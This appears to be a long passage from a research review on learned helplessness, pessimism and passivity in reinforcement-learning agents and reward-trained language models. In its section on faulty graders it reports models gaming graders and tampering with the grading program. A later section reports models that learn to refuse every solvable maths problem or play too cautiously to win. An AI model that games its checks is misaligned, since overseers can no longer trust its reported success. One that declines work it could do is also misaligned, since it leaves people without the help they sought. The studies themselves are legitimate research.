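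*Connect the Dots* (2026) gives a short proof that a habit spreads to other tasks when the training tasks favour one action. In each task, a context indicates which of two actions is right. The agent's log-odds of choosing an action are the sum of a term that depends on the context and a bias that applies in every context. If each action is right equally often in training, the agent learns to follow the context. If one action is right too often, training builds up a bias towards it, and the agent does poorly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

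Suppose waiting is usually right during training, so the bias on pressing falls to −1.5, and a context that favours pressing adds only 1. In that context the log-odds of pressing are −0.5, so the agent presses 38 per cent of the time when it should always press. In a new room where the context adds nothing, it presses 18 per cent of the time. It would be a mistake to call this agent pessimistic, because the bias contains no forecast of failure.

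In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) deliberately built agents with a habit of this kind. Each agent has a simple default policy, and its main policy incurs a penalty for departing from the default. This design helped agents learn new tasks in a familiar domain. In a maze where one goal came up more often than another, the default policy on its own headed for the frequent goal regardless of the instructions.

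The same arrangement could hold back an agent whose past tasks had mostly rewarded waiting. Suppose its default policy presses 2 per cent of the time, the penalty has a weight of 0.25, and the agent correctly predicts that a press will earn a net 0.8. The best compromise between reward and penalty sets the log-odds of pressing at

ln(0.02 / 0.98) + 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ −0.7,

so the agent presses about a third of the time. It remains mostly passive, with an accurate forecast, until the default itself changes.

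### A prior learned across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning is the most direct way to give an agent a generalized expectation. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) tested this method on slot-machine games and other simple tasks. A network with a memory works through a long series of different tasks, and at each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward across all the tasks, and the memory is reset at the start of each one. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task only through its memory.

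The experiments in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) support the view that activity in this memory works as a belief about the current task. The agent's initial belief comes from its training tasks, so an agent trained mostly on hopeless tasks should begin each new one with pessimistic expectations.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020) tested this in *Learning Not to Learn* with a choice between two slot machines. The safe machine always paid 0. For each task, they drew the risky machine's average payout from a bell curve centred on −1, and individual payouts varied around that average. The risky machine is better in about 2 per cent of tasks if the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, and in about 31 per cent if it is 2.

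When the range of tasks was narrow, the agents learned never to try the risky machine, and they kept to the safe one even in test tasks where the risky one was better. The same happened with a wider range of tasks when payouts were too erratic for an agent to learn their average in the time it had. Training with such erratic payouts comes closest to training with low control, because an agent in Huys and colleagues' casino model treats erratic payouts as a sign of little control. Here, though, the agents' choices always determined which machine paid them.

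As conditions worsened, exploration stopped abruptly at a boundary rather than fading gradually. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks near this boundary, in conditions just good enough that exploring was still the better strategy. Some explored and learned, while others gave up exploring altogether. All had trained on the same range of tasks from different random starting weights, so some ended up more pessimistic than their experience warranted.

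An agent that never tries the risky machine never gets evidence about it, so researchers cannot tell from its behaviour whether it could still learn. They could test this by forcing it to play the risky machine several times when that machine pays well. If the agent then switches, it had a pessimistic prior. If it goes straight back to the safe machine, it may have a fixed habit or may never have learned to use such evidence.

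A second experiment tested agents outside their training range. A maze held a small reward in a fixed place and two larger ones whose locations changed from task to task. Agents given only a short time in each training maze learned to walk repeatedly to the small reward, while those given longer learned to search for the larger ones. Lange and Sprekeler then gave all of them 100 steps. The less time an agent had been given in each training maze, the worse it did, because it kept behaving as though a search would take too long. This is good evidence that meta-training can give agents a general expectation that exploring is not worthwhile, and that the expectation persists where it is false. However, the experiment only tested expectations about time and did not test expectations about control.

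Training can also teach agents to avoid exploring when exploring would earn more reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) used a set of slot machines in which one known machine always paid more than the average machine but less than the best. Finding the best machine helps only if the agent then keeps returning to it, which an untrained network does not do reliably. Exploring therefore lowers the agent's total reward at first, and training steers it towards the known machine. After that, the agent gets no practice at using what it might discover, however long training continues.

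A standard meta-trained agent scored 56.1 in this game, compared with 5.2 for random play and 127.7 for an agent that learned separate policies for exploring and for collecting rewards. When Norman and Clune changed two of their three games so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, standard agents did considerably better. In the original games, exploring was a bad idea for an agent that was not yet competent, and avoiding it kept the agent from improving. The failure therefore involves both a low expectation of exploring and a skill the agent never acquired.

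Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied how long each training task lasted. Their network was a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, but its tasks were slot machines and mazes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, agents scored 0.704 when a slot-machine task lasted 30 rounds on average and 0.043 when it lasted one. They concluded that exploration disappears when tasks do not repeat.

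The drop is weak evidence that the agents learned a reluctance to explore, because the test tasks became shorter along with the training tasks. With one round per task, no agent can use what it discovers. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration strategy that uses nothing learned from earlier tasks, fell slightly further, from 0.614 to −0.066. Training an agent on one-round tasks and then testing it on 30-round tasks would show whether it had become unwilling to explore.

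None of these experiments varied whether rewards depended on the agent's actions. The earlier calculation of when a pessimist should test a button suggests how one could. With the same penalty and reward, a test press is worthwhile when the share of rooms with a working button exceeds

1 / (3T + 1),

where T is the number of trials in each room. With ten trials, the threshold is about 3 per cent. Meta-training on rooms where 2 per cent of buttons work should produce an agent that never presses, while training with 5 per cent should produce one that presses once in every new room. In a building where every button works, the agent trained with 5 per cent would recover immediately, and the agent trained with 2 per cent would never find out. To separate control from reward, a researcher could deliver just as many rewards in the rooms with useless buttons, at times the agent cannot influence.

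### Early experience and the ability to learn

In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias", a tendency of reinforcement learning agents to rely too heavily on their earliest experience. In an extreme test, they updated the network of a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of data. The agent never recovered during the normal training that followed.

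In another of their experiments, an agent that had updated too often on its early data performed badly, but a new network learned quickly from the data this agent had collected. The old network could not learn from the useful data it had, which points to a reduced ability to learn rather than a pessimistic expectation. Periodically resetting the network's last layers, while keeping the stored data, largely solved the problem.

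The same check would probably give the opposite result for SpireZero's abandoned card. While the agent refused the card, its new games contained almost no examples of the card working, so a new network trained on those games would have had little to learn from. Pessimism keeps an agent from collecting evidence, which is a different problem from damage that leaves it unable to learn from the evidence it has.

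Long training on changing tasks can also leave a network less able to learn new things, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the size of the learning steps matters more than the length of training, which early researchers saw as the main cause. In an early version of Wang and colleagues' agent, which trained with large steps, nearly half the units went dormant, meaning that their activity was no more than a tenth of their layer's average. This version became far worse than an untrained network at fitting new targets.

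The researchers copied that agent's behaviour into a new network and continued training it with steps about 30 to 40 times smaller. After billions of decisions, none of the six resulting agents had dormant units in its main layers, and all six fitted new targets as well as a fresh network. After a game update, a network trained for 3.5 billion decisions adapted as fast as a new network that had learned to imitate it. A general loss of learning ability is therefore unlikely to explain why SpireZero refused the restored card for so long. Schulz used language models to test the separate question of whether control itself affects plasticity.

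Chance events early in training may also lead similar agents to behave differently. In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, 1,000 simulated agents faced the same severe level of threat. About 70 per cent chose a built-in "helpless" option an average of 20 per cent of the time, and the rest almost never chose it. The paper attributes the split to the random order of early events, though differences in starting weights could also have contributed. The option reflects an expectation of low reward, but the simulation never moved the agents to a milder world, where that expectation would have been false.

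### The indoor-training effect

If an agent learns to expect little control when its actions only loosely affect outcomes, training in a noisy world should do harm. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) reported a result that looks like this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They created 60 variants of the video games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, random noise let the game jump to positions that no legal move could reach. In others, the ghosts or the opposing paddle behaved differently. One group of agents trained in the altered game and another in the original, and both then played the altered game without further learning.

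In many of the variants, agents trained without noise scored higher under noise than agents trained with it. Bono and colleagues compare this to tennis players who master the basics indoors before playing in the wind. The results average 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

A pessimistic expectation is also an unlikely explanation. The test was as noisy as the training, so an agent that expected little control would have been right. The agents in the main experiments also kept a separate value for each position and action, so they could not form a general expectation about control. The noise probably left them with less accurate values after the same number of games. The test also could not reveal a change in learning ability, because the agents did not learn during it.

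Agents trained without noise also tended to do better than agents trained with it when both groups had tried much the same actions in the same positions, and worse when they had not. However, Bono and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man that, by their own definitions, suggests the opposite. A test for pessimism would reverse the design by putting both groups in a game where their actions work reliably and checking whether the noise-trained agents try too little.

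### Inaction in a trap

Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, applies the idea of learned helplessness to agents that get stuck. The agents had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to reach a goal worth 10 points, with a penalty of 0.01 for each ordinary step. Every move in a 5-by-5 block at the centre carried a larger penalty, which Shahid gives as 0.1 in one place and 2 in another. Over ten runs, a standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values of actions, almost never reached the goal, and neither did a version that earned extra reward for curiosity. Once inside the block, both stayed for nearly all of the 500 steps.

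Shahid's remedy is a second network that predicts upcoming penalties. Shahid interprets a high prediction as a sign of helplessness. If the prediction passes a threshold while the agent is inside the block, the program replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one. Agents with this addition learned to escape and usually reached the goal.

However, the agents kept control inside the trap. Every move worked the same inside the block as outside, and three moves in any direction from its centre led out. The agents could not choose to wait, so "inaction" meant moving in a repetitive loop.

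Expecting little reward does not explain the behaviour either. With the smaller penalty and the discount factor of 0.99 that Shahid used, staying in the block indefinitely is worth about −10, while walking out and never finding the goal is worth about −1.3. Even an agent that expected never to find the goal should therefore leave, which suggests that the stuck agents had learned inaccurate values.

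The study doesn't include the most important comparison, which is with identical agents trained on the same grid without the trap. There was one goal among 400 squares, so a standard agent might have failed on an open grid too. Another useful comparison would be with an agent that makes extra random moves in the block without any measure of helplessness. The remedy forced a random move at most once every 11 steps, but the standard agent already moved at random on at least one step in ten during training, so the size of the improvement is hard to explain.

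Shahid also tested the trained agents on two new traps without further learning. In one, 90 per cent of moves failed, and in the other, any move sent the agent back to the start. The standard agents failed in both, but they had never solved the original task, so their failure does not show that helplessness had spread. The improved agents succeeded, but the programmer had told their control system where the trap was.

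### Disorder-like agents

An agent can also become passive because a researcher changes what it is rewarded for. Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, produced seven states resembling psychological disorders, each by altering a single reward term or the discount on later rewards. For "depression", Prasad penalised forward moves, and their share fell from 81 per cent to zero as the penalty grew. If the penalty is large enough, staying still is a sensible response and requires no false belief.

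For "anxiety", the agent received a penalty that grew with the share of known threats in view. Prasad describes the underlying measure as perceived control, but it depends only on what the agent can see and would not change if the agent's actions stopped working. The "post-traumatic" state is closer to the animal experiments because it came from a shock on one square of the shortest route to the goal, but the agent could always avoid the shock by taking a detour.

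The states therefore came from altered rewards, not from a loss of control. What happened afterwards is more relevant. Prasad took the most severely affected agents and continued training them, either with the altered term in place or without it:

| State | Behaviour measured | Term kept | Term removed | After forced exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | – |
| Compulsive checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 | – |
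| Addiction | Time on the drug square | 0.68 | 0.00 | – |
| Depression | Share of forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 | – |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Choice of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The agents that had pursued an artificial reward or thrill stopped once it was gone. The anxious and traumatised agents mostly kept avoiding a route that had become safe enough to use, because the alternative still worked and they rarely encountered evidence that they no longer needed to avoid the first route. Offering a reward for taking the feared route did not help, because they never took it. Prasad then penalised the alternative route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. The agents returned to the feared route and kept using it after the penalty ended, much as the passive dogs recovered after experimenters dragged them across the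 shuttle box.

This recovery is consistent with evidence correcting a mistaken expectation, but the exposure also trained the agents to take the feared route. After exposure, they chose the risky goal 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary agents, so the exposure probably did more than correct the expectation. The groups were also small, with five agents per condition before exposure and 10 to 15 after it.

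Prasad tested persistence only in the environments where the agents had learned their avoidance. A further experiment reproduced the depression-like and addiction-like states in a three-dimensional world, using new agents trained there from the start. It showed that the same reward changes can produce these states in another setting, but it did not test whether an agent that became passive in one world would stay passive in another.

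## Language models trained on rewards they do not control

Reward training adjusts a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. In the most common procedure, the model answers the same problem several times, a grader scores the answers, and a small change to the weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually a program that checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the model's code on tests. If the scores don't depend on the answers, the model has no control over its rewards, much as a yoked dog has no control over its shocks.

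### What uncontrollable rewards can teach

Suppose the model gives eight answers, and answer i earns a reward rᵢ and has a cost cᵢ. Its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − cᵢ) − mean of (rⱼ − cⱼ) over the other seven answers.

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If all eight answers earn the same reward and none incurs a penalty, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. This holds whether all eight succeeded or all eight failed, so a thousand impossible problems would teach the model nothing. The Q-learning agent described earlier stores how much reward an action brought, so it can learn that a room yields little reward. A model whose answers are scored only against one another gets no information about the general level of reward, so uniform failure can't teach it to expect little reward.

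Random rewards change the weights. When an answer happens to earn a reward and most of the others don't, it becomes more likely, but the next time a different answer may be rewarded. If every answer has the same chance of a reward, the advantages average to zero and the model drifts in no particular direction.

A cost gives the drift a direction. Suppose half of the eight answers press a button, each press costs 0.2, and rewards arrive at random. A press then has an average advantage of about −0.11, and waiting has one of about +0.11. In general, if the model presses with probability p and the learning rate is η, each update changes the log-odds of pressing by an average of

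−0.2 η p(1 − p).

The change shrinks as pressing becomes rare but never turns positive, so the model gradually learns to wait. Learning this requires no belief about control, because the update only lowers the probability of one answer.

Some training methods compare each answer's reward with a second network's forecast instead of with the rewards of other answers. If the forecast starts too high, then during a run of failures, training makes whatever the model tried less likely until the forecast falls.

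### Random rewards that improved a model

Random rewards sometimes make a model better at mathematics, although according to this arithmetic they should not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

They attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, an answer's probability can rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running it, in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent after training on spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to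 help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed the explanation. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of the words and word fragments that Qwen2.5-Math produced in training, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. When they switched clipping off, random rewards often still improved the model. Clipping concentrated the model's answers on fewer possibilities.

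Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their answers in a harmful way. That can explain why strong models suffer less, but not why they improve, since the average push towards correct answers is zero in their own equations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the model had seen the test problems before. Given 60 per cent of each problem's text, it could complete more than half of the problems word for word, compared with about 4 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

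The dispute is unresolved, but every explanation involves something the model had before the random rewards began. None of these papers reports that a model became passive. But if random rewards can strengthen a common habit, they might also strengthen a habit of giving up in a model that already had one.

### Schulz's yoked copies

Schulz tested the effect of control directly, using pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Schulz first taught the model to answer B and then A in the two-turn game described earlier. In the main phase, one copy in each pair had control over its rewards. It earned a reward of 1 on 90 per cent of plays when it answered B and then A, and on 10 per cent when it gave any other sequence. The other copy, called the yoked copy, received its twin's rewards. Either copy lost 0.2 for starting with B.

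Each copy made 64 updates of eight plays. Across eight pairs, that came to 4,096 plays on each side:

| Answers | Copies with control | Yoked copies |
|---|---|---|
| B then A (rewarded, with a cost) | 4,039 | 634 |
| A then A (no cost) | 23 | 2,369 |
| Other sequences | 34 | 1,093 |

The yoked copies drifted towards the low-effort answer, as the arithmetic predicts. But their twins answered correctly almost every time, so both must have received a reward on roughly nine plays in ten. The yoked copies therefore had good reason to expect little control over their rewards, but no reason to expect few of them.

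Schulz then kept only the weights and trained each copy on the game with new answer symbols, X and Y. The copies learned each of the four possible sequences in a separate run of 32 updates. Averaged over the four sequences, the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more in expected reward, after costs, than their yoked twins (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16). They were ahead in all eight pairs.

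Practice can explain some of this, because the advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, on the one sequence of the four that had earned the rewards. But the copies with control also learned the two repeated sequences (the same answer twice) faster. They started behind their twins on both, and after four updates their probabilities of giving the right sequence were 10 and 12 points higher than their twins'. By the sixteenth update the two groups were level and close to the maximum, so control affected how fast the copies learned but not their final performance.

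The result held when Schulz repeated the experiment with eight newly trained starting models (3.02 points, positive for all eight) and with four starting models of Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times as large (3.90 points, positive for all four). All the copies had kept practising the reverse of the rewarded sequence in a second game, and the advantage for that sequence was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero.

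### Benefit from control or harm without it

The most important comparison for helplessness is with the reference copies, which learned nothing from rewards. Schulz trained them from the eight new starting models, along with a fresh pair of yoked twins for each:

| Comparison | Difference in points gained | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
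| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had never been yoked, and possibly slightly faster. The data are consistent with a deficit of at most 0.22 points. Almost all of the gap between the twins therefore came from the benefit of having control. The default-passivity account predicts this result for a learner without a stress response, but the learned-expectation account does not.

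The cost could have hidden some harm from the random rewards. It pushed the yoked copies in a consistent direction, so learning to avoid it may have been useful training in itself. Schulz acknowledges that the comparison measures the effects of the cost and the random rewards together.

Schulz also had another group of copies, the "clones", each imitate the answers that one of the copies with control had given, in the same order but without the rewards for individual plays. The clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. So most of the benefit in this experiment could have come from practising one answer consistently, which control had led those copies to do.

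### Identical answers with different rewards

The second experiment removed the difference in what the two copies practiced. Schulz wrote out every answer in advance, and both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order. In each update, two of the eight plays had the answer B then A, and two earned a reward. For one copy, the rewards always went to the two plays with that answer, while for the other they went to two plays chosen without regard to the answers. Training on rewards unrelated to the answers no longer put a copy at a disadvantage.

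With two rewards among eight plays, a rewarded play has an advantage of 6/7 and an unrewarded one −2/7. In the first copy, B then A gets 6/7 every time. In the second, it gets 6/7 a quarter of the time and −2/7 otherwise, which averages to zero.

The new task had three possible answers, three turns and a different format, and Schulz taught it by supplying the correct sequence. Over the first eight updates, the copies whose rewards had followed their answers gained 8.67 points more than their counterparts (7.71 to 9.45), and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. This is strong evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters even when the answers are the same. The experiment had no reference copies, so it provides no evidence of harm. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards have to follow the answers, or whether any training that keeps pushing in one direction would have the same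 effect.

For the first experiment, Schulz correctly predicted which twin would learn faster before the new task began. When a network's weights change slightly, its answers change almost in proportion. A simplified copy therefore needs only the network's current answers and a table, known as the Jacobian, of how much each answer would change if each weight changed. Schulz ran the 32 updates on these simplified copies and saved the predictions before training the real networks. The predicted advantages on the four sequences ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages ranged from 3.27 to 5.39.

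The simplified copies with control learned faster because each training step moved their answers further in the right direction. Their starting answers contributed almost nothing. When Schulz gave both twins the same Jacobian but let them keep their own starting answers, the predicted advantage nearly disappeared. When the twins exchanged Jacobians, it reversed.

### What the speed of learning can reveal about expectations

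In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, learning speed is an ability, something a model can do when a task calls for it. A pessimistic expectation would appear as a disposition, affecting what the model chooses to do while leaving its abilities intact. A copy might therefore learn quickly from any evidence it gets but still avoid gathering evidence.

Schulz's tests would largely have missed such a copy, because neither could reproduce the trap that keeps a pessimistic agent passive. In the first experiment, each update in the new task used the model's exact probabilities for all four sequences instead of a sample of plays. If a copy gives the right sequence a probability of 1 per cent, eight sampled plays will miss it 92 per cent of the time, and the copy will learn nothing about it. An exact calculation moves the copy slightly towards that sequence on every update. In the second experiment, Schulz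 supplied the right answer.

A new version of the first experiment could let the copies play the new game themselves and record how often they chose the first answer once its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It would also need larger models and more than the 512 plays each copy had. Schulz suggests doing the experiment in a real training run by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of the problems. If control helps later learning, the model should learn its next task more slowly as that share grows.

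### Graders that make mistakes

Real graders already provide a mild version of this experiment. A grader may reject a correct answer because of its format, or accept a wrong program because the tests are too weak. The usual measure of its quality is

J = p(reward | correct) − p(reward | wrong).

J is the probability that a correct answer is rewarded minus the probability that an incorrect one is. These are the two probabilities in Maier and Seligman's definition of control, with answering correctly as the response. A perfect grader has a J of 1. When J is zero, the model can't influence its rewards by being right. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a language model improves whenever J is above zero, drifts when J is zero, and gets steadily worse when J is below zero.

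Language models can learn even when they have little control over their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. On average, a correct answer then had a 60 per cent chance of a reward and a wrong one 40 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on the mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, so tolerance varies a good deal. The harm can also spread beyond the training task. In another experiment in the survey, a small Llama model's score on a test of general science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with an unreliable grader. The score alone can't show whether the model lost ability or stopped trying.

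Grading errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found, because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that when a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In a different experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, because the language model judging them sometimes accepted empty answers. The models that gave empty answers had found a response that earned rewards, though they would look helpless to an observer.

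Models exploit graders more readily when honest work is rarely rewarded. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model could tamper with the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed, and it went back to honest answers before trying again and succeeding. It succeeded most easily when rewards for honest answers were scarce. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models took shortcuts mainly on medium and hard problems, and that one model began taking them only after longer reward training.

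This could reflect a low expectation of succeeding honestly, but on hard problems that expectation may well be accurate. A generalized low expectation would make the model cheat even on problems it could easily solve. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that cheating learned in one game carries over to other programming tasks. But models cheated less on the harder set of problems, where cheating was also more difficult, which suggests that they had learned a way to earn rewards more than a low expectation of success. Exploitation is not inevitable either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak tests accepted some wrong programs throughout training, but the share of these programs did not grow.

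### Problems the model never solves

A group of failed answers produces no update, so the main danger of very hard problems is that the model learns nothing from them. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using small language models trained from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80 per cent of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. One failure may be bad luck, but after two or three the model should switch to the hammer.

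If the lock has changed in 5 per cent of games, the probability that it has changed is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. Before reward training, the models chose the hammer at nearly the same rates (22 and 56 per cent). Afterwards they chose it 10 per cent of the time after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and 77 per cent of the time after two. Ordinary failures during reward training made the models better at deciding when to switch, and there was no sign that they became generally reluctant to try.

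However, when the original games showed a switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Reward training reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the models almost never tried the hammer. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the models had never had a bad experience with the hammer.

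Whether a model learned to switch depended on how many groups of answers contained at least one success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups, it had an even chance of doing so. If one answer in a thousand succeeds and each group has 16 answers, getting 35 such groups takes about 2,200 groups in total. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, which had previously seemed out of reach. Successful runs usually generalised widely, learning to switch for all nine combinations of obstacle and tool in the test. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 points for a combination on which the model had never tried the alternative during reward training.

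In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models trained only on hard problems steadily got better at ones they had never solved before, but gradually forgot how to solve easier ones. A model that had generally given up would not have kept improving on the hardest problems, so these models had not become generally helpless, although failing at easy tasks after a period of hard ones resembles helplessness.

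### Tools that fail

Agents that use tools, such as a program that runs code, have more opportunities to give up. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how reward training can accidentally discourage tool use. The model gets one reward at the end, which makes every step it took more or less likely in future. A tool call that worked therefore becomes less likely if the model later makes a mistake. Models also tend to retry after a call fails, so unsuccessful attempts contain many calls, and training discourages each of them. In the experiments, however, the models kept calling tools about as often as before. A smaller share of those calls ran successfully, which looks more like a loss of skill than like giving up.

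Tool use can also disappear for good reason. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a model that could zoom in on parts of an image. The share of attempts in which it zoomed in fell from about 20 per cent to about 2 per cent, but its accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent, so there is little reason to call it pessimistic. In other cases the cause is technical. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, traced sudden breakdowns to a sharp rise in the probability of a few formatting symbols. The models were still able to use the tools, but their requests were no longer in a valid format.

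Practice with unreliable tools may even make a model more persistent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested models on tools that failed temporarily. A model trained only with working tools failed 808 times, and in 380 of those cases it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. A model trained with disrupted tools failed 702 times and gave up in about 240 of those cases. Because trying again could succeed, the training was closer to the experience of control that protected dogs and rats than to uncontrollable shock.

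### When giving up earns a reward

Ordinary reward training makes models less willing to give up. A guess is sometimes right, but "I don't know" is never rewarded. Whenever another sampled answer to the same question succeeds, refusing gets a below-average reward, and training makes it less likely. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that such training could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80 per cent.

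They then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying it didn't know. Refusals returned and carried over to a different subject. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1 per cent when trained without the unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on answerable mathematics problems stayed the same on one test and fell by 2 to 8 points on four others. Some of the loss may come from refusing problems it could have solved, but accuracy figures don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Other training methods avoid the loss. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a model learned to recognise 58.9 per cent of unsolvable problems and also became more accurate on solvable ones, helped by a penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

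Rewarding a model for giving up can teach it to give up too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a safe fallback. In one test, a small non-language network could either cross a maze to a goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. When the reward for retreating was 0.4, the network soon retreated every time, although the goal was always reachable. A language model learned to answer "I don't know" to every mathematics problem in its training set, and another played Minesweeper so cautiously that it never lost and never won.

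Suppose an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the fallback earns 0.4. Falling back is the better choice at that success rate, so training makes it more common. Once the model falls back 99 per cent of the time, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains a success, so the model has almost no chance to improve. Arora and colleagues prove that the update shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain, so training can do almost nothing to change a model that always gives up.

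Their remedy gives rarer successes more weight. With it, the model that had refused every mathematics problem solved 21 per cent and refused 58 per cent. The Minesweeper model won 77 per cent of its games, more than a model trained without any reward for caution.

Of the reward-training results described here, this collapse most resembles helplessness, because the models stopped attempting tasks they could have learned to do. But lack of control did not cause it, since the models' actions determined the outcome throughout. It may not involve a false expectation either, because a model that rarely succeeds is right to expect failure until it has practiced more. Arora and colleagues did not test whether the collapsed models gave up on other tasks.

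Making a model answer every problem can show whether it gives up on problems it could solve. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports such a test on a model that could otherwise abstain. The model failed on 86 per cent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent of all problems. Its caution was mostly justified, although it solved about one in seven of the problems it would have declined. Running the same test on two copies of a model, one of which had spent part of its training on problems with uncontrollable rewards, would show whether that experience makes a model give up where it would have succeeded.

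## Agents trained in games with defecting partners

An agent whose partners always defect might come to expect defection from everyone it meets. Researchers have trained many agents that defect, but their defection is weak evidence that they expect others to defect, because in the game researchers use most often, defecting can bring a higher reward than cooperating whatever the partner does.

### Choosing a game in which expectations matter

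In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Suppose they meet only once and the partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), so defecting is better by

1 + q.

The gain from defecting is positive for every value of q. An agent certain that its partner will cooperate gains 2 points by defecting, and an agent certain that its partner will defect gains 1. Both should defect, so we can't tell from their choices which one is the pessimist.

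A stag hunt is a better test because cooperating is the best choice only if the partner is likely to cooperate too. Suppose each player earns 4 if both cooperate, a player who plays safe always earns 3, and a player who cooperates alone earns 0. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average, so it beats playing safe only when p is above 0.75. If the partner would always cooperate, a player who wrongly expects a probability below 0.75 and plays safe loses a point every round.

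Suppose an agent begins as though it had already seen nine partners cooperate and one defect, which is a Beta(9,1) belief. It puts the chance of cooperation at 0.90 and cooperates. After ten defections its estimate is 9/20, or 0.45, and it plays safe. It then moves to a group whose members always cooperate. After n observations of their choices, its estimate is

(9 + n) / (20 + n),

which reaches 0.75 at the 24th observation and passes it at the 25th. But an agent that plays safe earns 3 whatever its partner does, so its own payoff carries no information about the partner. Unless it can see the partner's choices directly, it never makes those 25 observations, and it stays in the same sampling trap as an agent that has stopped pressing a button.

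Small changes to the payoffs can greatly affect how long the pessimism lasts. In another common version, playing safe earns 3 if the partner cooperates but only 1 if the partner defects. Cooperating is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5, and an agent that plays safe can tell from its own payoff what its partner did. With the same history of ten defections, it recovers after three observations. A researcher who used this version could easily miss a pessimistic expectation that would have lasted indefinitely in the first one.

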